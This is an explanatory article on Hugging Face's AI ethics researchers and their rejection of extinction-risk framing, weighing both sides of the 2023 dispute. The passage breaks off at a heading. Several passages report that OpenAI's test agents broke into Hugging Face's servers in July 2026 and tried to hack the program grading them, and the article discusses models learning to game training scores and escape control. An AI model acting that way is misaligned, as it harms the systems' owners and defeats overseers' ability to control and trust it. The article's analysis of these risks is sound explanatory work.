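# Hugging Face's AI ethics researchers, open science and the rejection of existential-risk framing

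## Hugging Face, its ethics researchers and the dispute of 2023

Hugging Face is an American company that runs a website where people share artificial intelligence (AI) models and datasets. It also employs researchers who study how AI affects people, institutions and the environment. The best known are Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, and Sasha Luccioni, who measures AI's energy use and left the company in 2026. In 2023 several hundred scientists and executives warned that AI might cause human extinction. Mitchell and Luccioni objected that such warnings draw attention away from the damage AI already does.

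The people who gave the warning included two winners of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science. The disagreement has consequences for law. A government that fears extinction above all has reason to license the most powerful models or stop companies from publishing them, while one more concerned with discrimination or pollution may prefer that companies publish more, so that outsiders can examine what they have built. Hugging Face has a commercial stake in this choice because its business depends on people publishing models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers.

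### From a chatbot to a platform

Three French entrepreneurs, Clément Delangue, Julien Chaumond and Thomas Wolf, founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016. They named it after an emoji, and their first product was a chatbot app for teenagers. They later released the model behind the chatbot as open source, and then rebuilt the company around tools for sharing models.

A model, in this sense, is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, which developers call parameters or weights. A training process adjusts these numbers repeatedly until the program does well on a mass of example data. A sharing site is useful because training a large model is expensive, but copying the finished weights costs very little. A university group can download a model it could not afford to train, then test it, adjust it with its own data and publish the result. Wolf, the company's chief science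 officer, created two of the software libraries that make this easier, Transformers and Datasets, according to the World Economic Forum's *Thomas Wolf*. Contrary Research's *Hugging Face*, a profile for investors, describes the company's ambition as being the GitHub of machine learning, a reference to the site where programmers store and exchange code.

In September 2026, Hugging Face had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 18 million users, according to Nvidia figures reported in Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. In July 2023, when most reporting on AI dealt with OpenAI, a researcher in *Inside Hugging Face* (2023), from HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, judged Hugging Face much more relevant than OpenAI to the everyday work of a machine learning developer.

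Anyone can browse and download public models from Hugging Face for free. The company makes money by selling PRO accounts for individuals, plans and support for teams and large firms, storage, and Inference Endpoints, a service for running trained models on computers that Hugging Face manages. Its revenue was about $150 million in 2025. Investors including Salesforce, Google and Nvidia valued the company at $4.5 billion in August 2023, and Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion.

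### BigScience and BLOOM

In 2021 few organizations outside the largest technology companies could build a large language model, a system trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce more. Hugging Face and several other research groups set out to build one in public through a project called BigScience. *3+ Years of ML & Society at Hugging Face*, a 2025 retrospective from Hugging Face, dates the project from January 2021 to May 2022 and counts more than 1,000 participants. Their model, BLOOM, came out in 2022 with 176 billion parameters and worked in many languages.

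BigScience is the company's founding example of open science, in which researchers share data, code, methods and results so that outsiders can check the work and build on it. While the project was still going on, the organizers brought in specialists in law, ethics and the environment, who could study the model with direct access to the engineers. Giada Pistilli, a philosopher, co-chaired the working group on ethical and legal questions. Yacine Jernite, a language-model researcher, co-organized the project and ran its work on data.

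BLOOM appeared a few months before ChatGPT made language models a consumer product, and most of the open models that followed came with much less than BigScience had tried to share. Two terms mark the difference:

- **Open weights** describes the release of a model's trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it.
- **Open-source AI** is a stronger form of openness. It also covers the code and information about the training data, with freedom to use and change them.

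Someone who has only a model's weights can test how it behaves and alter it, but cannot trace a prejudice in its answers back to the texts it learned from without knowing about the training data. Closed systems allow even less, since users can only send requests to a model on the developer's computers and get answers back. However, the developer of a closed system can withdraw a model or cut off a user, whereas nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied.

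### The Machine Learning and Society team

When BigScience ended, some of the Hugging Face staff who had worked on it wanted to continue that kind of research. Their group became the Machine Learning and Society team, which reached its third anniversary in June 2025. Jernite, Pistilli, Luccioni and a colleague, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee, wrote a retrospective on the team, so they are describing their own work. They count more than 60 pieces of research and group them under sustainability, the agency of individuals and communities, and the economic and regulatory conditions in which AI develops.

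The first of their working principles is to "start from the AI we see". The team picks research questions from activity on the company's own platform, where it can watch many communities build and use models. This has the advantage of letting the researchers study existing systems that they can measure. It also skews their agenda, because dangers from future systems, or from models that a company keeps on its own computers, will not show up in activity on a sharing site. The topics in Hugging Face's *Overview of ML & Society Projects* include environmental costs, effects on individuals, democratic decision-making and geopolitics, but extinction and the loss of human control over AI are not among them.

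Mitchell joined Hugging Face in 2021, after a public break with Google. She had founded Google's Ethical AI team and led it with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. In 2020 the two published a paper with colleagues arguing that large language models entrench social inequalities, partly because companies put size ahead of safety. Gebru left Google soon afterwards. Mitchell then searched Google correspondence for evidence to support Gebru's claims of discrimination and harassment, according to a source in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Google locked her account in January 2021 and fired her on February 19.

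Mitchell and Gebru told TIME that Google had forced them out, while Google says that Gebru resigned and that Mitchell broke its code of conduct. Google finished an internal investigation of Gebru's exit on the day it dismissed Mitchell, but Axios noted that it did not release the findings. Outsiders therefore have no published inquiry to check either account against.

Hugging Face then had about 60 people, according to Tech Brew's *AI-ethics pioneer Margaret Mitchell on her five-year plan* (2021). Mitchell's first task was to build tools that check training datasets for bias, she said in Bloomberg's *Fired from Google after critical work, AI researcher Mitchell to join startup*. She was already known for the model card, a structured document that developers publish with a model, describing its intended uses, training, test results and limits. She became the company's chief ethics scientist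 and still held that post in February 2026, when she spoke at a Cairo conference covered in The Indian Express' *‘Ethics precedes regulation’*.

Before joining Hugging Face, Luccioni did her postdoctoral research in Montréal under Yoshua Bengio, who later took the other side of the dispute and was one of the two Turing Award winners to sign the extinction warning. At Hugging Face she was AI and climate lead, and she worked with Boris Gamazaychikov of the software company Salesforce on the AI Energy Score, which ranks open models by efficiency. In May 2026 the two left their employers and announced the Sustainable AI Group, a Montréal research and advisory firm that helps businesses measure the environmental effects of the AI they use. Luccioni is its chief scientific officer. She told BetaKit that such a firm would be hard to start in the United States at present (*Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce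 leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*).

Pistilli has a doctorate from the Sorbonne on the ethics of conversational AI and once worked on human rights at the European Parliament. At Hugging Face, she does philosophical work and runs the platform's content moderation. The Tech Policy Press page *Giada Pistilli*, still online in August 2026, lists her as the company's principal ethicist.

Jernite leads the team. According to his biography on the American Civil Liberties Union's page *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*, he completed a doctorate at New York University on language modeling and medical uses of machine learning, then held a research post at Meta.

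Irene Solaiman came from OpenAI, where she worked on the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 and tested them for social bias. She joined Hugging Face in 2022 as head of global policy and became chief policy officer in 2025. In spring 2026 she was still publishing under the company's name, with an article on the state of open source on the platform. SCAI's *Irene SOLAIMAN* (2023), a conference biography, describes her as an expert in AI safety whose research includes value alignment. People often associate such work with the opposite camp in the dispute.

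### The two warnings of 2023

Alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals and respect the limits their developers intend. Many alignment researchers fear that a system far more capable than today's could pursue some other goal and that nobody could stop it. This is one route to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Present harms are damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, surveillance, nonconsensual sexual imagery, unlicensed use of other people's work, and pollution.

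The two sides sometimes use the same words for different things. Mitchell told TIME that women and people of color had been talking for 20 years about systems that reflect human values. She complained that companies had now taken up the idea in an "oversimplified mathematical way", without asking whose values they meant. In her view, the problem is who builds AI and whom they leave out. An alignment researcher could agree with all of that and still think that controlling very capable systems is a separate technical problem, one that a more diverse workforce would also have to solve.

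The first of the texts that set off the public dispute was an open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in March 2023. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed it, according to the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They asked for a six-month pause in the development of the largest AI models, citing "an out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds". Elon Musk signed the letter, but few people from the leading AI companies did.

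Two months later, on May 30, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from A.I ..." This time, the more than 350 signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton also signed. They had shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the technique behind modern AI. Hinton had left Google that month so that he could speak more freely about AI's potential harms. LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, had not signed when the statement came out.

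The signatories probably differed because a pause would have halted the leading companies' work on their main product for six months, while the May statement committed nobody to anything. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short, to unite experts who disagreed about the nature of the risks or about the remedies. He also described it as a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced such fears in private. Because it was so short, the statement did not specify how extinction would happen, how likely it was or when it might come.

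The sentence also left out present harms, and several of its signatories were racing to build the technology they warned about. Altman supported a rule that would require makers of the largest models to obtain a government license. The Hugging Face researchers, who replied publicly to both texts, found the warnings suspect for these reasons. But these facts do not show that the warnings were false. Bengio and Hinton did not run AI companies, and an executive with a commercial motive can still make a sound argument.

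### Who speaks for Hugging Face

Hugging Face's researchers publish papers, essays and interviews under their own names, and the views of Mitchell or Luccioni are not automatically the company's. Delangue speaks as chief executive, often about open-source AI. In November 2026, after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, Delangue wrote on X that Hugging Face would "keep fighting for open-source AI, harder than ever", as quoted in Mint's *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*. The company's formal responses to government and regulator requests for comment come closest to an official position.

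In practice, the researchers' individual work overlaps with the company's policy work. Hugging Face says that researchers, lawyers and engineers across the company do its policy work, with no separate department for it, so the same researcher can write an essay as an individual one month and help draft a company document the next. The company's public list of about three dozen policy items runs from June 2022 to March 2026 and covers the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom. It includes Delangue's testimony to a House of Representatives committee in June 2023 and a statement Mitchell gave to a Senate forum that November.

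The list contains no company statement on existential risk. This is weak evidence of the company's views, because the items are responses to questions that governments chose, on subjects such as copyright, accountability and the release of model weights. The omission does not establish that the staff disagree about extinction or that management has declined to take a view. Without a company statement in the list, a claim about what "Hugging Face" thinks of existential risk needs to cite a named speaker or document.

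## The argument that talk of extinction misdirects attention

Mitchell and Luccioni criticized the March 2023 pause letter. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. She added that the letter's account of AI benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, which had published it. Luccioni told the news site Motherboard that the letter was "essentially misdirection", in a comment that the blog Birchtree reproduced. She wanted lawmakers to deal with existing harms, for instance by making companies disclose more about their training data or limiting where and when anyone may use language models.

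The case that they and their allies make combines five claims:

1. AI already harms identifiable people.
2. Nobody has described extinction scenarios precisely enough to study or prevent them.
3. Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war makes speculation look as well founded as known dangers.
4. The warnings help the companies that issue them, by advertising how powerful their products are and by shifting responsibility from makers to machines.
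5. Attention and money are limited, so concern about extinction takes them away from present harms.

A reader can accept some of these claims and reject others. A critic needs only two of them to show that talk of extinction does damage: that AI harms people now, and that the talk draws attention away from those people. The other claims are reasons to think that the talk does society little good to make up for the lost attention.

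### Stochastic Parrots and the reply to the pause letter

The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), which Mitchell co-wrote under the name "Shmargaret Shmitchell" before her break with Google. The title compares a language model to a parrot, which repeats words without understanding them.

Bender and colleagues asked whether developers had thought enough about the risks before making language models ever larger. BERT, a model from 2019, had 340 million parameters and 16 gigabytes of training data. Switch-C, from 2021, had 1.57 trillion parameters, more than 4,000 times as many, and 745 gigabytes of data. The paper's first objection is the environmental harm from this growth, which falls hardest on marginalized communities that are also the least likely to benefit. Datasets had also become too large for anyone to document properly.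 Text from the internet overrepresents dominant viewpoints, so a model trained on it picks up prejudices that its makers may not know about.

Two further objections concern how people respond to the models. High scores on standard tests encourage researchers to keep building larger systems, even though, in the paper's view, these systems manipulate the form of language without understanding it. Readers also tend to find meaning in fluent text, which makes abusive or prejudiced output more hurtful and false output more convincing. The paper recommended that developers weigh environmental harm and financial cost first, and collect no more data than they can document.

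These risks come from choices about data, energy and products, and companies could make those choices differently. None of the risks requires a machine with goals of its own. Mitchell and her coauthors were therefore unhappy to find their work cited in a letter about "powerful digital minds". They replied three days after the letter, on the website of the Distributed AI Research Institute, or DAIR (2023). Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* names the reply's four signatories as Gebru, Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell.

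The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to help people tell synthetic media from real media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting the very long-term future is among the most important moral tasks, and called it a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. Longtermism may describe the Future of Life Institute's views, but it doesn't explain well why people in general fear extinction. Extinction would kill everyone now alive, so a person can want to prevent it without caring about the distant future.

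### Harm to identifiable people

DAIR's reply listed people it said AI was already hurting, including immigrants who face automated border controls, workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the outputs of generative systems, and artists whose work companies had taken for profit. The researchers wanted these people to have a say in decisions about AI, and they distrusted both technology executives and academics who depended on Silicon Valley for money. Their argument was partly about who should set priorities, since people harmed by a technology know things about it that its makers do not.

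In her 2023 TED talk, *AI Is Dangerous, But Not For The Reasons You Think*, Luccioni recalled that a stranger had written to tell her that her work would end humanity. She told the audience that nobody knows what will happen in 10 or 20 years, but that "some pretty nasty things" are going on now. As an example, she described using a tool built by Spawning.ai, an artists' organization, to search LAION-5B, a huge dataset of images and text, for pictures of herself. Two of the pictures it found were of her, and the rest probably showed other women named Sasha. Artists who want to sue over the use of their work need proof that it was in the training data, which the tool can provide.

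According to the summary in Video Highlight's *AI Is Dangerous, but Not for the Reasons You Think*, Luccioni also discussed Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when a facial recognition system wrongly identified her as a carjacking suspect. Such systems work less well for women of color than for white men. Luccioni's other example of bias was image generators that mostly portray scientists as white men. She presented the Stable Bias Explorer, a tool that lets people see how image models depict different professions.

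The claim that AI harms people now is the best supported of the five, and it does not depend on the others. It holds whether or not AI could cause extinction. Present harms are also easier for policymakers to address, because a victim can testify, a company can change its product, and often a law already applies. But an example such as a wrongful accusation shows only that a harm occurs. Anyone who ranks present harms above even a small chance of extinction also has to say how common and severe those harms are, and why the chance of extinction should count for less.

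### Are extinction scenarios too vague to study?

Mitchell told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", the threshold at which the pause would apply. Without a measure of power, no regulator could have decided which projects had to stop. The extinction statement in May gave regulators even less guidance. Errors in facial recognition are much easier to study than the risk of extinction, because researchers can measure the error rate for different groups, change the system and measure again. They have no past extinctions caused by AI to count.

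The complaint about the pause letter's threshold is fair, but better drafting could fix it. A law can define powerful models by the amount of computation used to train them or by their results on particular tests. The broader idea that a risk without precedent cannot be studied is harder to defend. Scientists study such risks with models and by examining smaller events that could lead to larger ones. Climate researchers, for example, use physical models and the changes they can already observe to project conditions that no human society has experienced.

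The equivalent for AI would be a system that goes beyond the limits its developers set, as OpenAI's agents did in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Investigators can read the records of such an incident and test safeguards, but they cannot derive a probability of extinction from it, because much more would have to go wrong first and the later steps remain much less clear than the early ones. The charge of vagueness therefore still applies to estimates of the probability of extinction, but no longer to the whole idea that developers might lose control of a system.

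Luccioni's remark that nobody knows the future is also a reason not to rule out a catastrophe. She did not claim to know that AI is harmless in the long run. TED made the stronger claim that "AI won't kill us all" in its publicity for the talk, which Video Highlight reprints.

### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

Critics object that the May statement gives a speculative danger unearned credibility by listing extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Pandemics have killed many millions of people, and nuclear weapons destroyed two cities in 1945, so a reader may assume that the evidence for all three dangers is similar.

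In a footnote to DAIR's reply, Mitchell and her coauthors made a related complaint about the pause letter, which had listed eugenics as an example of something "potentially catastrophic". Eugenics is a real practice that has harmed people since the 19th century, and classing it with possible future disasters made a documented harm sound hypothetical.

Hendrycks, whose center published the May statement, drew another historical parallel at the time, likening the moment to the atomic scientists' warnings about their own invention and quoting J. Robert Oppenheimer, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. The parallel is weak as evidence because Oppenheimer was recalling a bomb test he had watched, and the signatories in 2023 had seen nothing comparable.

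However, this objection depends on the previous one. If researchers had good evidence that AI could cause extinction, comparing it with nuclear war would not give it false credibility. The statement was also about priorities, which depend on how bad an event would be as well as how much is known about it. Governments spend heavily on preventing a full nuclear war between major powers, although none has ever happened.

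### Whom the warnings serve

Mitchell thinks AI is less powerful than many people claim and that talk of the end of the world helps the companies promoting the technology, according to Perrigo's short TIME profile, *Margaret Mitchell*. The reasoning is that a company that calls its product dangerous enough to end civilization is also telling investors and customers that it is extraordinarily capable. Dylan Baker, a research engineer at DAIR, called the May statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" and said they were bluffing, though he thought most of them meant well.

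All three infer a motive from a benefit. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion and a reason to look for evidence from people with nothing to sell. But a drug company may sell more pills by advertising how strong they are, and the pills may still be dangerous. Mitchell's comment to Reuters was about a different group, the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which the Musk Foundation was a major donor. Readers could suspect Mitchell in the same way because Hugging Face has its own commercial stake, but that would be an equally poor reason to dismiss her arguments.

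Her belief that people overestimate AI is a claim about what the systems can do, so it needs checking against each new generation. *Stochastic Parrots* described the language models of 2021, and the models of 2026 can do much more. The paper's points about training data depend less on what models can do, since prejudice can pass from a dataset into a very capable model as easily as into a weak one.

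Another complaint is about responsibility. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," Mitchell and her coauthors wrote in DAIR's reply. When people describe a program as a mind, they start to treat it as the source of what it does, and it becomes harder to see the role of the company that chose the training data and sold the product. The four authors wanted the law to make companies document their data and model design, and answer for what the models produce.

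The argument holds even if every signatory was sincere, and it does not require anyone to dismiss the risk of extinction. Someone who expects AI to escape human control has more reason than most people to hold its builders responsible before they release it.

### Competition for attention

In her TED talk, Luccioni proposed to discuss "current tangible impacts" instead of future existential risks. In doing so, she assumed that people must choose between the two. Sometimes they must, because a parliamentary hearing lasts a few hours and a foundation can spend its budget only once. In other settings, a frightening story about AI may attract readers and lawmakers who had never thought about the subject, and some of them may go on to ask about discrimination or copyright.

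Hendrycks told Popular Science that it would be reckless to attend only to present harms or to ignore them. He was describing how people should divide their concern, whereas Luccioni worries about how they actually do. Experiments can help show whether one concern displaces the other. If it doesn't, the charge of misdirection fails, but people like Woodruff have as strong a claim on lawmakers as before.

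Some remedies would also address both sets of concerns. Mitchell and her coauthors endorsed the pause letter's proposal for watermarks. Luccioni told her TED audience that better tools for measuring AI's effects might make future models more trustworthy and, she joked, "maybe less likely to kill us". Disclosing training data could help both a lawyer in a discrimination case and a researcher checking whether a model has learned something dangerous. Conflicts arise when a measure helps with one problem but hinders work on the other, as a ban on publishing model weights might.

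### AGI as a research goal

Many extinction scenarios begin with artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people across most mental tasks. In June 2025 Mitchell told the Financial Times that AGI was "just vibes and snake oil", a remark quoted in Slashdot's *AI Ethics Pioneer Calls Artificial General Intelligence 'Just Vibes and Snake Oil'*. She gave her reasons at greater length in a machine learning conference paper she co-wrote, *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025). Its 16 authors came from universities, nonprofits and companies, and included two people from Google and two from Hugging Face, Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh, but not Luccioni.

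The paper identifies six traps that keep researchers from choosing good goals and argues that talk of AGI makes them worse. One is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they want the same thing. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports the paper cites, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft set a different test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A lab could make great progress toward one of these targets without coming close to the other.

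Vague goals also produce bad science, because nobody can say what result would count as failure. The paper criticizes a study that treated a model's ability to link objects with their visual surroundings as evidence of "imagination". Unless the researchers first define imagination, no experiment could show that the model lacks it. The third trap the paper describes is treating a goal as purely technical when it depends on values. For example, someone has to decide which abilities are worth having before calling a machine intelligent.

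The remaining traps concern how the field picks its goals and who takes part:

- In a "goal lottery", luck or money selects a goal that has little merit of its own. Researchers chase the top score on a popular test, for instance, because it brings them attention, even when the test is a poor guide to how a model performs in use.
- "Generality debt" builds up when developers call a system general so that they can put off deciding what it is for. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions, and a system meant for every situation has none.
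- "Normalized exclusion" leaves out affected communities, experts from other fields, and researchers who cannot afford the computers that large models require.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let a wider range of people help choose them. If the field insists on a single aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings as a fallback. That aim is at least as vague as AGI and fits badly with their call for specific goals.

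They also consider the reply that a better definition of AGI would solve these problems. They concede that proposals such as levels of AGI, modeled on the car industry's levels of self-driving automation, might avoid some of the traps. They still prefer to drop the goal, partly because the term carries so much cultural weight that interested parties can attach "utopian or dystopian characteristics" to it when they ask for power and resources.

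This is good advice about research, but it does not settle how dangerous AI is. Companies can build a harmful system without agreeing on what to call it. People who fear extinction could accept the paper's conclusion, since they also want companies to stop racing toward AGI.

### The vocabulary of AI

Mitchell told TIME in 2023 that if she could change one thing about public discussion of AI, it would be the abuse of polysemy, the use of one word for different things. Her example was "learn", which means something different for a machine than for a person. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) develops a similar complaint in detail. Travis LaCroix and Fintan Mallory are philosophers at Durham University in England. The paper came out at a Montréal conference in June 2026 and gives Luccioni's affiliation as Hugging Face, although she had left by then.

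The three authors coin the word "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight". It means using a technical term for its everyday associations, then falling back on the technical definition if someone objects. One of their examples is "agent". Google describes AI agents as systems that pursue goals and show reasoning, planning and memory. The authors reply that, in engineering terms, such a system is a loop in which a model generates text, a program reads the text and operates other software accordingly, and the process repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

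They make the same point about "alignment". The public hears a promise that machines will share human values, while engineers usually mean something narrower, such as training a model on people's preferences between answers. Programmers called unintended behavior in older, rule-based programs a "bug". That word places the fault with the people who wrote the program, whereas "misaligned" suggests a disagreement between a machine and humanity. This change in wording helps explain the shift in responsibility described earlier.

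LaCroix and colleagues then connect this vocabulary to fears about superintelligence. People who already believe that programs think and want things will more readily believe that a program could turn against them. LaCroix and colleagues therefore blame the same words for both hype and panic, and add that in either case the "end-goal" is hype that helps to accumulate capital. This last step goes too far, because people can fear superintelligence without having any such goal. Earlier in the paper, they stress that glosslighting needs no intention to deceive, only incentives and predictable misunderstandings, and they allow in a footnote that some prominent researchers may sincerely believe what they say.

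A plainer word also does not make a system safer. The agents that broke into Hugging Face a few weeks after the conference would have done so whatever they were called. But a plainer description helps investigators ask better questions, such as who started the loop, what software they let it operate and why it did not stop.

### What the two have said since 2025

Luccioni's second TED talk, *We're doing AI all wrong. Here's how to get it right*, came out in October 2025. She criticized large data centers' energy consumption and recommended small models as a fairer and more sustainable alternative. In an essay from her time at Hugging Face, *AI Doesn't Need More Energy, It Needs Less Concentration of Power*, she rejected the belief that AI's future is already decided. A handful of technology companies now dominate AI development, and she wanted many people and organizations to take part.

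In 2026, after leaving Hugging Face, she told an interviewer that massive general-purpose models are "really not the way to do it", according to Trellis' *The computer scientist demystifying AI and sustainability*. She also argued that businesses should fit AI into their existing ethics and governance rules instead of treating it as something that needs completely new ones. Few people who fear extinction would agree, since they usually think existing rules were not designed for a technology that could escape control. Her emphasis has moved from criticizing the warnings to promoting a different kind of AI, but the paper with LaCroix and Mallory shows that she has not been persuaded by them.

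Mitchell's criticism of AGI in 2025 continues her complaints from 2023 about misleading words and an insular industry. According to an excerpt in OODA Loop's *Margaret Mitchell*, she told the Financial Times that she had seen the "first glimmers" of AI's present direction around 2015, when only a very small group was noticing the problems. In 2025 she, Luccioni and two Hugging Face colleagues also argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, partly because giving such systems more control leaves people with less.

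## The case for putting extinction risk first

People who put extinction risk first can accept everything that Mitchell and Luccioni report about wrongful arrests and unlicensed art. They argue that AI is becoming more capable rapidly, that nobody can yet guarantee that a highly capable system will do what its developers intend, and that some failures would be permanent. If this is true, even a small chance of human extinction justifies working on the problem now, before such a system exists.

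Hinton puts the probability that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, a November 2026 report, and he had recently warned that the US Congress had "maybe a year" left to act. He and Bengio gave interviews in late 2025 about why they were still worried. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which introduces the interviews, describes this group's shared view that without more regulation, the industry could rush toward systems it cannot control.

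### How quickly AI is improving

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Coding ability matters more to this argument than most other skills because AI companies can use it to build better AI. If each model helps engineers build a stronger one, progress could keep speeding up, a process called recursive self-improvement.

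Models have done some early work of this kind. Willison (2026) notes in *Open letters about AI development* that OpenAI used its model Sol to cut the cost of running its models by 20%, and that the Chinese model Kimi K3 designed a chip to run a small model built on its own architecture. Both are useful engineering, but neither is close to a model designing its own successor without human help.

A year earlier, the evidence seemed to favor the skeptics. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users when it came out in August 2025, and David Sacks, the White House's AI czar, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", as quoted in Obsolete. That autumn, the best AI agent could complete only 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test based on real computer-based jobs, according to the AI Safety Newsletter, which the Center for AI Safety publishes. The center had reason to stress how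 capable AI was, so its low figure is more credible than a skeptic's would be. However, the figure predates all 2026 models.

The argument requires only that AI's abilities grow faster than the methods for controlling them, so it does not depend on companies' claims that they are close to automating AI research.

### Why developers cannot guarantee control

A model develops its goals through training, and a high training score does not reveal what those goals are. The model may score well because it has learned the aim its developers intended, or because it has learned what earns a high score. Two models that differ in this way can pass the same tests and then behave differently from each other in a situation the tests did not cover.

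Researchers could tell them apart if they could follow how a model reaches its decisions. But Amodei, whose company does a great deal of this research, acknowledges that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models (Olson, 2026, *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*). His main example of the danger is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents also tried to hack the program grading them (quoted in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models*). Evan Hubinger, who used to lead alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in a post that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", or AI far more capable than any person (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world*).

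Some alignment researchers have become much less worried. In the 2010s, they expected advanced AI to resemble AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go by playing against itself and learned nothing about human values. Language models instead learn from human writing and pick up a good deal about what people value. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. He thinks current methods will be enough.

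Garriga-Alonso is right that the problem has changed. Few people now doubt that a model can work out what its users would want. But knowing what people value does not make a system act on it, just as a con artist can understand honesty without being honest. The July attack is evidence that models can still fail in this way, at least when developers have turned down their safeguards for a test.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

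When a facial recognition system leads police to arrest the wrong person, a court can clear her, and the company can fix or withdraw the product. She can't get back the time she spent under arrest, but other people can learn from the mistake. Engineers usually make a technology safe by this kind of trial and error, but it works only if small failures come before the fatal one, because nobody would be left to learn from extinction.

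Many researchers expect developers to have time to learn how to make AI safe as the models improve. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told Transformer that his team can improve its safeguards step by step with each advance in the models. Garriga-Alonso says that training a new model costs so much, and progress has been so smooth, that no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, still fears that there won't be enough time to learn this way.

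Recursive self-improvement is the crux of their disagreement. If progress stays gradual, incidents like the July attack are warnings that developers can study and act on. If AI starts to improve itself quickly, there may be few warnings and little time between them. Smooth progress so far is some evidence that progress will stay gradual, but people did most of the research behind it and may not do most future research.

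### Weighing a small chance of a very large loss

The argument for early work often uses expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a government can pay for only one of two programs. A public health program will certainly save 100,000 lives. A program of research on controlling AI will reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 10,000. With 8 billion people alive, the research saves an average of 800,000 lives:

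8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000

By this calculation, the research is eight times as valuable, even though it will almost certainly make no difference. The two programs would be equally valuable if the research reduced the chance of extinction by 1 in 80,000. Some people would also count the future generations who would never be born, which would make the loss far larger, but the research comes out ahead without them.

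The obvious objection is that nobody can measure the reduction, even by experiment. If it is 1 in a million, the research saves only 8,000 lives on average, and the health program is a much better choice. The research might even increase the danger, for example by making companies confident enough to build more powerful systems sooner. An estimate of the total risk, such as Hinton's, does not help much, because even a large risk gives a government no reason to choose one program over another if nobody knows how to reduce it.

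Estimates of the total risk also vary enormously:

- Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.
- David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of extinction in January from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.
- Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, told CBS that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030.

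Huang's and Hubinger's estimates could both be correct, because Huang's stops at 2030 and Hubinger's runs several years longer. Dalrymple's change of mind is harder to explain. His estimate fell by a factor of about seven in one revision, which suggests that such numbers reflect an expert's overall impression rather than anything like a measured rate. Huang also said that people who warn of the end of the world must have ulterior motives. But his company sold the chips that a slowdown would make less valuable, so a reader who discounts warnings from AI executives has the same reason to discount his reassurance.

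Supporters can reply that refusing to give a probability does not avoid the problem. A government that does nothing about extinction is acting as though the risk were negligible, and it has no measurement to support that either. This is a good reason to do some work on the risk, but a much weaker reason to put that work ahead of everything else, because the ranking depends on probabilities that nobody has. Multiplying probability by stakes would also put almost any frightening scenario first if someone claimed high enough stakes, so there has to be some evidence for the danger before the calculation is used. The July attack and the problems with training provide some, though only for the early stages of such a disaster.

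### The 2026 calls to slow down

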